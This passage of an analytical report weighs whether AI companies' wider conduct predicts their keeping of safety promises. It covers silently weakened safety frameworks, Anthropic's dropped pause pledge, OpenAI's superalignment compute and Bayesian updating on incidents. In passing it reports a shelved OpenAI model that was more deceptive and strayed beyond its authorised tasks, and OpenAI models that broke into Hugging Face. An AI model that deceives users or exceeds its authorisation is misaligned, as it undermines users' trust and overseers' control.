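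There is no public evidence that Google combined the records with its users' accounts, so DeepMind may have kept its promise in the narrowest sense. But Streams became a Google product, which many people thought DeepMind had ruled out. In 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let a patient sue on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, because their circumstances differed too much for a single claim. No court has decided whether DeepMind misused the data.

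An official who relied on DeepMind's assurance in 2016 overlooked that DeepMind's parent company could reorganise it. Any safety promise made by a subsidiary carries the same risk.

### Meta's privacy order

Meta, then called Facebook, settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2011 over claims that it had deceived users about their privacy. The resulting order, which took effect in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information. Like BP's agreement with OSHA, the order was legally binding.

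In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order for years. It said Facebook let apps collect data about a user's friends, even when those friends had tried to restrict who could see it. This access had helped Facebook persuade developers to build on its platform. The FTC also said the company had asked for phone numbers for security and then used them for advertising. Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

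Much of this came out because of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook learned of the problem in 2015 but did not tell most of the people affected until newspapers exposed it in 2018. The order had required regular outside assessments, but these are of little use if the assessor doesn't look in the right place. During that period, the accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

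Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible. He controls most of the shareholder votes, so nobody else at the company could have overruled him. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating the revised order too, which Meta disputed. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors over the cost of the affair, and the two sides settled in July 2025 on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

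### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in a few months in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde, and ran them without air-pollution permits. The site is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had poor air.

The company maintained that temporary turbines did not need permits in their first year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, disagreed. It published aerial photographs from spring 2025 that showed 35 turbines. When the city's mayor said only 15 were running, the group produced thermal images showing 33 giving off heat.

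In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, which opponents appealed. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency made clear in a new national rule that turbines like these need permits even if they are temporary. The rule undermined xAI's interpretation, but it was not a finding that the company had broken the law. A similar dispute has followed over turbines that xAI installed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

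xAI does not deny running turbines without permits, so the argument is about whether it needed them. It gained speed, at a time when it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google. Of the episodes involving Google, Meta and xAI, this is the one in which a company most plainly chose speed over caution at its neighbours' expense.

### What the record lacks

Most outsiders don't know whether an AI company pays its partners on time. Britain makes large companies publish how quickly they pay suppliers, but the United States has no such general rule. Companies also seldom make the news for honouring an inconvenient contract, so ordinary good conduct is largely missing from the public record.

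Secrecy also hides some of the worst conduct. Anyone who looked into OpenAI's treatment of departing staff before May 2024 would have found almost nothing, because the misconduct included exit agreements that barred people from mentioning them. Companies with similar clauses today might also appear to have clean records.

Settlements also keep some evidence of how companies behave out of the public record. When Musk's company dropped Apple from a lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI in 2026, the judge refused to let even OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). Many employment disputes go to private arbitration and never reach a public court.

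What outsiders know about a company also depends on who has sued it. Much of the evidence about Altman became public because Elon Musk, one of the world's richest men, spent two years suing him. Nobody has forced Anthropic or Google DeepMind to hand over as many of their founders' private messages about governance. Reporters also pay little attention to smaller developers such as Cohere.

This record contains little about Chinese developers. South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, but that is a competitor's allegation. Much less is known about how these companies treat their staff, boards or business partners. Chinese journalists work under censorship,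 and Chinese courts do not give plaintiffs the broad access to a company's internal documents that Musk's lawyers had.

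## How AI companies have kept their safety promises

Companies publish their safety promises, and sometimes evidence of how they acted on them, so outsiders can learn more about these promises than about pay disputes or supplier contracts. Researchers have scored this material for many companies at once, but none measured how often a company keeps a promise once doing so becomes expensive. This is what the official most wants to know, and she has only a few cases to judge it from.

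### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined them over the next year. They promised, among other things, to let testers attack their models to find flaws, to protect unreleased models from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the companies' voluntary commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if information it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Apple scored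 lowest, at 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not mean a company broke a commitment, though. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some of the companies hardly develop models, and Meta had less to protect because it released the weights of its main models at the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and mainly complain that nobody set up a way to check whether companies kept their commitments.

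High scores are also hard to interpret. The researchers deliberately ignored leaks and press reports, so misconduct that only journalists had uncovered couldn't lower a company's score. They also couldn't tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, a company would probably describe a new model's abilities anyway, because doing so is partly advertising. The official can conclude that OpenAI documented its safety work better than most companies, but not that it would hold back a finished model, because hardly any of the 30 indicators required a company to give up revenue.

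### What happens to promises when companies revise them

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) studied how companies change their frontier safety frameworks. He collected every version he could retrieve from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each commitment, he recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it, and whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would have learned of the change.

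Of the 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies gave some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions. In those eight, 30% of the changes were "silent", meaning the company's account didn't touch on them at all. The figure rises to 64% if changes also count as silent when the account mentions only their general subject.

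When Google DeepMind dropped a reference to a doubling of AI progress, its announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. This named the subject of the change, but few readers would guess from it that a number had been removed. OpenAI is a plainer case. The first version of its framework promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The second left such testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its change log mentioned this.

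The next table uses Zhu's counts for five companies. The last column uses the strict reading.

| Company | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | Changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32 | 94% | 57% |
| Anthropic | 117 | 88% | 62% |
| xAI | 66 | 65% | No account published |
| Google DeepMind | 39 | 59% | 63% |
| Meta | 24 | 46% | 67% |

Of the five companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most detailed frameworks and weakened the largest share of the promises they changed. A company with strict promises has more to loosen, so this doesn't make these two the least trustworthy.

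The 75% figure also excludes 173 new commitments. If each counts as a strengthening, the share of all changes that went towards less caution falls to 48%. A simple count can't settle which figure is fairer, because a deleted pledge to pause counts the same as a deleted list item.

Companies were less open about weakening a promise than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the gap was small, at 33% compared with 30%. So companies mentioned the subject of a change about as often in both cases, but were less likely to say which way they had moved when they weakened a promise. Zhu does not infer that they intended to conceal anything. The people who write change logs may simply emphasize the additions they are proudest of.

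The coding is the study's weak point. Claude, Anthropic's model, did most of it, including the checks on its own work, so it was judging its own developer and that developer's competitors. The only human who reviewed the results was Zhu, who had written the rules. The results don't flatter Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring. In a small sample, two other Claude models agreed with the final coding 94% of the time on whether an account had mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to separate clear announcements from partial ones, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64%.

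### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic kept one of its more demanding promises and dropped another. Its policy required stronger safeguards once the company could no longer show that a model gave little help to people making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025 and put the safeguards in place, including filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers.

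Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that teams with other priorities had to build the filters into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and decide who should get an exemption. He believes the company would not have done this without something very like the policy. He is not neutral, since he works on the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But the safeguards exist, and they cost the company something, though Anthropic calls the cost reasonable.

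The pledge to pause could have cost Anthropic far more, and the company began weakening it well before withdrawing it in February 2026. Under version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, if Anthropic couldn't provide the required safeguards at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. Part of the pledge remained in later versions, in which Anthropic still promised to stop training sufficiently capable models until their security was adequate.

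GovAI explains that the first version also had an escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the risk and press the American government to act.

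Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pledge are mostly about competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Besides the pressure to understate what its models could do, Karnofsky gives reasons that don't depend on rivals so directly:

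- The next level of safeguards was out of reach. Protecting a model from state-backed thieves would have meant pausing for years, or slowing down about as much.
- A pause might not have alarmed anyone. Nine months after Anthropic activated its biological safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, only an inability to show that it was low.
- Companies can't foresee the future well enough to choose good binding promises, and a bad one diverts safety staff from more useful work.

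He also says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic acted because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head the same week. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, who had read an early draft, gave TIME a bleaker explanation. He said Anthropic needed to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with its models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

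The critics mostly accept that a lone pause might have been a bad idea, but they object because people relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke commitments and made future trust harder, even if breaking them was right. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before the pledge became an obstacle. But he thinks it should stop using the word "commitment" for plans it feels free to abandon, and suggests "intending" instead.

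Some people described the pledge as firmer than others did. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he admits that the company gave the impression of binding itself and is responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post recalled that nearly every Anthropic employee he had discussed the policy with had called it an explicit commitment, unlike the vaguer assurance about not pushing the frontier of AI, and had told him to hold the company to it. He said Karnofsky, by contrast, had been consistent. If the commenter is right, outsiders had already discounted the disputed assurance about the frontier and were relying on this policy instead.

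Researchers at GovAI had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. Karnofsky goes further and doubts that any leading AI company will stop or slow down much because of such a policy. This agreement is more useful to a forecaster than the points the two sides dispute. Since someone who helped design these promises expects companies to break the most demanding of them, the official should start with a low estimate of the chance that any company will keep such a promise.

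Anthropic's conduct towards the Pentagon would have misled her. It refused to give up its limits on military use, at great risk to its business, within days of dropping its pledge to pause. Mowshowitz suggests a way to reconcile these decisions. He has more hope that an AI company will take a stand today than that it will keep a promise to take one later. A company that refuses today knows what it stands to lose and can see its opponent, but a pledge about the future gives it years to find reasons to change its mind.

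### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to give the team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited unnamed people familiar with the team's work in reporting that it never got the promised computing power. According to Quartz, they said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. When Leike left, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been struggling for computing power, which lends the claim some support.

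A later figure is more precise but comes third-hand. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises the New Yorker's investigation as finding that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. If that percentage measures the same thing as the promised 20%, the team got a tenth or less of what it was promised, but it may not. The promise covered the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company's supply was growing fast. OpenAI also didn't make clear whether the team would have a fifth of that computing power throughout the four years or a total to use up gradually. If it meant a total, an even split would be 5% of the mid-2023 supply each year, or 2.5% of the company's supply once that had doubled. The 1–2% the team reportedly got would still fall short of that, perhaps by half.

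Altman later described the promise differently, writing in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". That could include filters for existing products, which are very different from research on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI has published no figures that would let anyone check whether it kept either version of the promise.

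Although much of the evidence is anonymous, this is probably the clearest case of a company failing to keep a promise once keeping it meant giving up something valuable. Chips were scarce, and any chip the team used couldn't be used to train or run a product. Outsiders also couldn't see a shortfall. The incentive view predicts trouble in this situation. The case also fits the structure view, because the only people who could see the shortfall had to ask the company's leaders for the chips and had nobody above those leaders to appeal to.

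The official might have got some warning from OpenAI's conduct elsewhere, but it became known too late. OpenAI's exit agreements became public in the same month as Kahn's report, and until then they helped keep former staff quiet about matters like this one.

### Google's late report

Google was among the companies that promised the White House they would report on significant new models. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 article criticising several developers, calls this first report "light on details". Google said the release had been experimental, although the public could already use the model.

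The promise set no deadline, so Google can argue that it complied. But a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a model, and many of them had to decide without the report.

Google gained very little from the delay. If it broke its promise deliberately for so small a gain, that would be a bad sign, by the reasoning about petty dishonesty. If the report was late because it wasn't finished, the delay is evidence about how Google schedules its releases, not about its honesty. Either way, a company that doesn't finish a report before a launch may not finish a safety test either. The same article cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI had never promised a minimum, so the cut didn't break a promise, but it could make OpenAI's promise to test much less valuable.

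### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-6.1 Astra model comes closest to the official's hypothetical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had abandoned a release planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

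OpenAI held back a finished or nearly finished model despite having strong competitors and a launch date, which counts in its favour. Its best-known safety promise, the Preparedness Framework, is mainly about dangerous capabilities, so the company may have done more than that promise required.

How much OpenAI gave up by shelving GPT-6.1 is less clear. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only weeks. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and another incident would have been especially damaging because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer. In the model of penalties described earlier, the expected penalty for releasing GPT-6.1 was high, so OpenAI might have shelved it even if the company had no integrity.

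Still, someone who expected OpenAI to release whatever it could, based on the exit agreements and the testimony against Altman, would have been wrong about this model.

### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade but considered current models low-risk. The two men may disagree less about the danger than about whether a responsible company would keep building AI.

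David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, and it could cite GPT-6.1 Astra in support.

Neither departure is evidence of a particular breach. Robinson's complaint deserves more weight than most, because someone who writes a safety report sees what goes into it and what is left out. But "broken" could describe suppressed findings, impossible deadlines or unpleasant meetings, and only the first would mean that OpenAI had misled the public. The official would learn more from one specific claim that she could check against a published report.

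Safety staff can resign in protest only from companies that employ them, so a developer with nobody writing safety reports won't have staff resign over those reports.

### The two records side by side

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the broadest comparison of companies' safety practices. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows five companies' overall grades alongside the main episodes from both records.

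| Company | Conduct elsewhere | Safety promises | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused the Pentagon's demands; downloaded pirated books | Activated costly safeguards in 2025; dropped its pledge to pause in 2026 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Threatened leavers' equity; colleagues testified that Altman misled people | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; reportedly fell short on computing power | C |
| Google DeepMind | Moved its health app to Google despite assurances about patients' data | Published a late, thin safety report; loosened a danger threshold | C |
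| Meta | Paid $5 billion over alleged breaches of a privacy order | Softened its rule against releasing high-risk models | D+ |
| xAI | Ran gas turbines without permits | Removed its numerical limit on dishonesty | F |

The table seems to favour the character view a little. xAI has the worst grade and a poor record with its neighbours, and Anthropic has the best grade and the most impressive refusal. But the ordering depends heavily on the grades, which also give a company credit for research, transparency and good policies, whether or not it promised them. DeepSeek also got an F, but it has published no framework and so has few promises to break.

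The grades also partly reflect companies' conduct in other dealings. One of the six categories covers governance and accountability, and the Future of Life Institute criticises Meta there for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. If an index lowers a company's grade for how it treats staff, the grade will tend to match the company's record in that area.

The institute is an advocate as well as a grader, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, a French developer that came last, complained that the method penalises companies that let others download and modify their models. Axios also reports that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and those five ranked highest. Safer companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering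 also let them supply evidence that the others did not.

If the reviewers were equally harsh on every company, their harshness matters less when the official is comparing companies than when judging whether a C+ is good enough.

### The same retreat at four companies

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause when their models approach certain danger thresholds. The documents bear this out, though the changes differ in size:

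- OpenAI added its exception for releases by less careful rivals in April 2025.
- Google DeepMind added a provision later in 2025 that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.
- Anthropic's version 3.0 kept a promise to delay only if the company has a clear lead over its rivals.
- Meta's 2026 framework changed the rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

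Meta's change is smaller than it sounds. Under the old rule, staff were already supposed to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new rule still forbids release unless strong evidence shows that the safeguards have reduced it to that level.

Meta had paid billions over its privacy promises and Anthropic had built its reputation on caution, yet both loosened the same kind of promise within a few months of each other. This fits the incentive view, since three of the four changes refer directly to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

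The four companies faced similar competition, but they also worked from similar designs. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, and METR's introduction to the idea already proposed an exception for cases where incautious rivals rush ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. If the original design required more than any company could deliver, all of them would have had to loosen it sooner or later, even in a less competitive industry. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's retreat to excuse their own, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had retreated first.

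The structure view doesn't explain the retreat well. Anthropic has a trust that helps choose its directors, OpenAI has a non-profit parent with a safety committee, Google DeepMind has a corporate owner, and Meta has a founder who controls most of the votes. The promise weakened under all four arrangements. Anthropic's board approved the new policy, and a check on executives can't preserve a promise if the people doing the checking agree to drop it. A defender of this view could fairly reply that none of the four companies had given an outsider the power to refuse a revision.

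### Differences in openness

The companies differed more in how they retreated from their promises. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions. In June 2026, one revision replaced the numerical limit on lying that Gallagher had accused xAI of ignoring with a general statement about acceptable risk. By then, California's SB 53 required developers to justify material changes. Zhu found no such justification, but he doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, which doesn't define "material".

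Anthropic has published marked-up copies of five of its revisions, so readers can see every changed word. For the only one of these revisions that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up copy showed all five substantive changes, while the company's written description left two of them unclear.

Yet Anthropic published no marked-up copy for version 3.0, its largest revision and the one that dropped the pledge. Instead, it wrote about 14,000 words of explanation. It was frank about the pledge but, on the strict reading, failed to identify 58 of the 86 changes. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the separate document it uses to comply with the law, so nobody can check its summary of what changed in them.

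Meta is inconsistent in a different way. It stated its softer rule on high-risk models plainly in its change log. But in March 2025 it replaced the file of an earlier version without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available.

Someone who holds the character view could cite openness as the best evidence for it so far. xAI, which ran turbines and only later argued about permits, also changes its promises without explanation. Anthropic, which had made candour part of its identity, published its reasons for dropping a pledge. But incentives would produce the same difference, because Anthropic sells its models partly on its reputation for safety and so has more to lose if a reader discovers an unexplained change. Company structure would also produce it, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has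 a meaningful safety team, and without one there may be nobody whose job is to record changes to its promises.

Openness is useful to the official whatever causes it. If a developer reliably announces that it is dropping a promise, she has time to make other arrangements, so she doesn't need to believe that the promise will last.

### What so few companies can prove

Suppose someone ranked the five companies in the table by their conduct elsewhere, and someone else ranked them by how well they keep safety promises. If conduct and promise-keeping were unrelated, the two rankings would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly and a 4 in 120 chance of differing only by one swapped pair of neighbours. Near-perfect agreement would therefore happen by chance about 4% of the time. Looser agreement, of the kind the table might suggest, would happen by chance much more often.

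In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because both rankers would have read the news. Anyone who knows that xAI ran unpermitted turbines may judge its safety framework more severely, and vice versa. The five companies also aren't independent, since they hire one another's staff, copy one another's policies and react to one another's launches.

The pledge to pause is also a poor test of whether conduct in other dealings predicts promise-keeping, because all four companies that the index names weakened their pledges. Testing a predictor requires some companies that kept the pledge and some that didn't. If one of the four had kept an unconditional pledge through 2026 while a rival overtook it, that company's earlier treatment of its staff, partners and customers would be well worth studying.

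## How far one incident should change an estimate

Five companies are too few for a statistical test, but the official still has to decide what to make of each incident she hears about. If she gives a developer a 50% chance of keeping a costly safety promise and then learns that it has cheated a partner, how far should she lower that estimate?

Suppose that out of 200 developers like this one, 100 would keep the promise and 100 would break it. Suppose also that 15 of those who would keep it and 30 of those who would break it have cheated a partner. Of the 45 that have cheated, 15 would keep the promise. So if this developer has cheated a partner, the chance that it will keep the promise falls from 50% to 33%.

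The answer depends only on the ratio of 30 to 15, so it would be the same if 2 breakers and 1 keeper had cheated. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the developer would break its promise, and the ratio is 2.

The official can multiply odds instead of using imaginary developers. She starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the developer will break the promise. Multiplying by the ratio of 2 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a two in three chance that it will break the promise. The next table shows the results for other starting points and ratios.

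| Chance of keeping the promise at first | After a ratio of 1.25 | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 67% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% | 17% | 11% | 6% |

Kedia and colleagues found a 25% increase in SEC enforcement, a ratio of 1.25, which is about the strongest effect in the studies that compared companies' records. If broken safety promises followed the same pattern, which nobody has shown, a bad record would lower a 50% chance that a company keeps its promises only to 44%. The study of executives' marital infidelity found a larger effect, with a ratio a little over 2.

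The official learns less from a clean record than from a bad one. In the example, 85 keepers and 70 breakers have never cheated a partner, so learning that a developer has a clean record raises her estimate only from 50% to 55%.

### Several incidents, one cause

The official can multiply the ratios from several incidents only if the incidents are independent, meaning that once she knows which kind of developer she is dealing with, one incident doesn't make the others more likely. If she hears of three independent incidents, each with a ratio of 2, the odds are 8 to 1 that the developer will break its promise, which leaves an 11% chance that it won't.

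Incidents at the same company are seldom independent. Suppose an AI developer paid a supplier late, pressed departing staff to accept bad terms and gave investors a rosy forecast, all in a quarter when it was running out of money. Plenty of honest companies behave worse when they are short of cash, and one that does one of these things will probably do the others. If a company that will break its safety promises is 3 times as likely to do all three as one that will keep them, the incidents together should raise the estimated chance that the developer will break its promises from 10% to 25%.

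Incidents that share a cause don't always deserve less weight. If the cause was a chief executive who lies, and he will also decide whether to keep the safety promise, each further incident makes it less likely that the first was a misunderstanding.

### What makes an incident informative

An incident is informative if a company that keeps its promises would be unlikely to have it on its record. Five features help:

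- The same people decide. A contract that the chief executive approved is better evidence about a release he will also approve than one from a regional sales office.
- The company gained little. As the model of integrity cost showed, someone who breaks their word for a small gain will probably break it for a large one.
- The company hid it. People who honestly think they are behaving properly have less reason to hide what they do. Ordinary commercial confidentiality doesn't count for much, because almost every company insists on it.
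- It happened again after discovery. The first time might have been a mistake, but once somebody has pointed out the problem, carrying on is a choice.
- No law compelled better conduct. The company was then free to act as it liked, as it will be with a voluntary safety promise. This also makes good conduct more informative. Breaking a law can still be revealing, but mainly when the penalty was heavy.

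Suppose 30 breakers and 15 keepers have used an unfair exit contract, but only 20 breakers and 5 keepers went on using it after staff complained. Using the contract has a ratio of 2, and continuing to use it after complaints has a ratio of 4. The official should estimate one ratio for the whole incident rather than multiply separate ratios for each feature, because the features often occur together.

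### Two episodes with numbers

OpenAI's exit agreements and Anthropic's pirated books are suitable for comparison because neither company disputes the central facts.

| Feature | OpenAI's exit agreements | Anthropic's pirated books |
|---|---|---|
| Same people decide | Unclear: Altman signed the related papers but says he didn't know of the threat to equity | Yes: a co-founder did some of the downloading |
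| Little gained | Hard to value: former staff stayed silent | No: it saved a lot of money and time |
| Hidden | Yes: the agreements barred people from mentioning them | Partly: authors learned the details by suing |
| Continued after discovery | Yes after staff objected, no after the press reported it | No sign of it: Anthropic later bought books |
| No law compelled better conduct | Mostly, though whistleblowers allege that the contracts broke the law | No: copyright law applied |

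The exit agreements have more of these features. They were also unusual, at least in threatening equity that people had already earned. Downloading the books was less unusual, since Meta's staff apparently used the same pirate library as Anthropic. The official might therefore guess that 30% of breakers and 10% of keepers would have used such agreements, and that 60% of breakers and 40% of keepers would have downloaded the books. These percentages are invented, and the table shows what happens if she changes them. Every row starts from even odds.

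| Episode and assumption | Breakers | Keepers | Ratio | Chance of keeping a costly promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first guess | 30% | 10% | 3 | 25% |
| OpenAI, if Altman didn't know | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 40% |
| OpenAI, if he did | 30% | 5% | 6 | 14% |
| Anthropic, first guess | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 40% |
| Anthropic, if nearly every developer would have done it | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 47% |
| Anthropic, if the founders' own part in it was exceptional | 60% | 20% | 3 | 25% |

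OpenAI comes out worse on the first guesses, but the ranges overlap, and someone who believes Altman and is shocked by the founders' downloading would reverse the order. The estimate for OpenAI changes by 26 percentage points depending on what Altman knew, so one document that settled that question would help the official more than another collection of complaints.

A starting estimate of 50% may also be too high, since Karnofsky doubts that any leading developer would slow down much to keep such a promise. If the official starts at 20% instead and uses the first guesses, her estimate falls to 8% for OpenAI and 14% for Anthropic, and she shouldn't rely on either company.

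A full estimate would also include the companies' good conduct. If a company that keeps its safety promises were 1.5 times as likely to refuse the Pentagon's demands as one that breaks them, Anthropic's refusal would exactly offset the effect of the pirated books on its estimate. Giving the same weight to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would raise OpenAI's estimate from 25% to 33%.

### Why people hold dishonesty against someone

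Few people do this arithmetic. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people follow a rougher rule, which treats honesty and competence differently. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that people assume an honest person never acts dishonestly, while a dishonest person may act either way, depending on the incentives and who is watching. People therefore see one dishonest act as more revealing of character than one honest act. They judge competence the opposite way. They assume that even a skilled person sometimes fails but only a skilled person can do excellent work, so they give a success more weight than a failure.

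Kim and colleagues tested how this applies to someone who has been accused. They showed 200 business students a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter mentioned a rumour that the accountant had understated a client's capital gains in her last job. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

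An apology generally worked better than a denial when the rumour was about her knowledge. When it was about her honesty, students rated her integrity higher after a denial, and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. This pattern was absent from some measures, including a general scale of willingness to take a risk on her. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the unproven rumour alone lowered every rating.

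A denial can therefore help a company accused of dishonesty, whether or not it is true, so the official learns little from one. She should also be careful not to punish candour. OpenAI apologised for its exit agreements and Anthropic admitted to its own, and a rival that denied having any might look better only because nobody had leaked its agreements. But denial is risky. In a second experiment, when evidence of guilt emerged later, people who had apologised regained more trust than those who had denied the accusation.

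Small lapses don't seem to follow the same rule. In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017), Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues asked people in Italy and the United States about moderate traits and behaviour, such as leaving out some information. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to act unfairly than an unfair person was to act fairly. If people expect decent colleagues to slip now and then, a minor slip gives them little reason to change their opinion of a colleague.

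### When the harsher judgement is justified

Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, offer a simpler explanation. People give more weight to behaviour they think is rare, and they think immoral acts are rarer than moral ones. Rarity is a sensible guide up to a point, but a better test is whether the behaviour is much rarer among companies that keep their promises than among those that break them. If one in a thousand of each group would do something, it is very rare, but the official learns nothing from seeing a company do it.

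A single act of serious dishonesty often reveals a dishonest character in an individual, but this is much less true of a large company. Suppose each of a company's 5,000 employees has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something seriously dishonest at work in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is over 99%, so even a very honest company will almost certainly have such an incident. For five top executives with the same individual chance, it is about 0.5%. Judging character from one dishonest act therefore works tolerably well for the people who run an AI developer, but badly for the developer as a whole.

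Researchers also disagree about how firmly people hold a bad impression. Kim and colleagues argue that a reputation for dishonesty is hard to lose. Siegel (2018) found that people are less certain of their impressions of bad characters than of good ones, and revise them more readily. Under the odds rule, bad impressions should be neither harder nor easier to reverse than good ones, because a ratio of 2 in a company's favour cancels a ratio of 2 against it, whichever came first.

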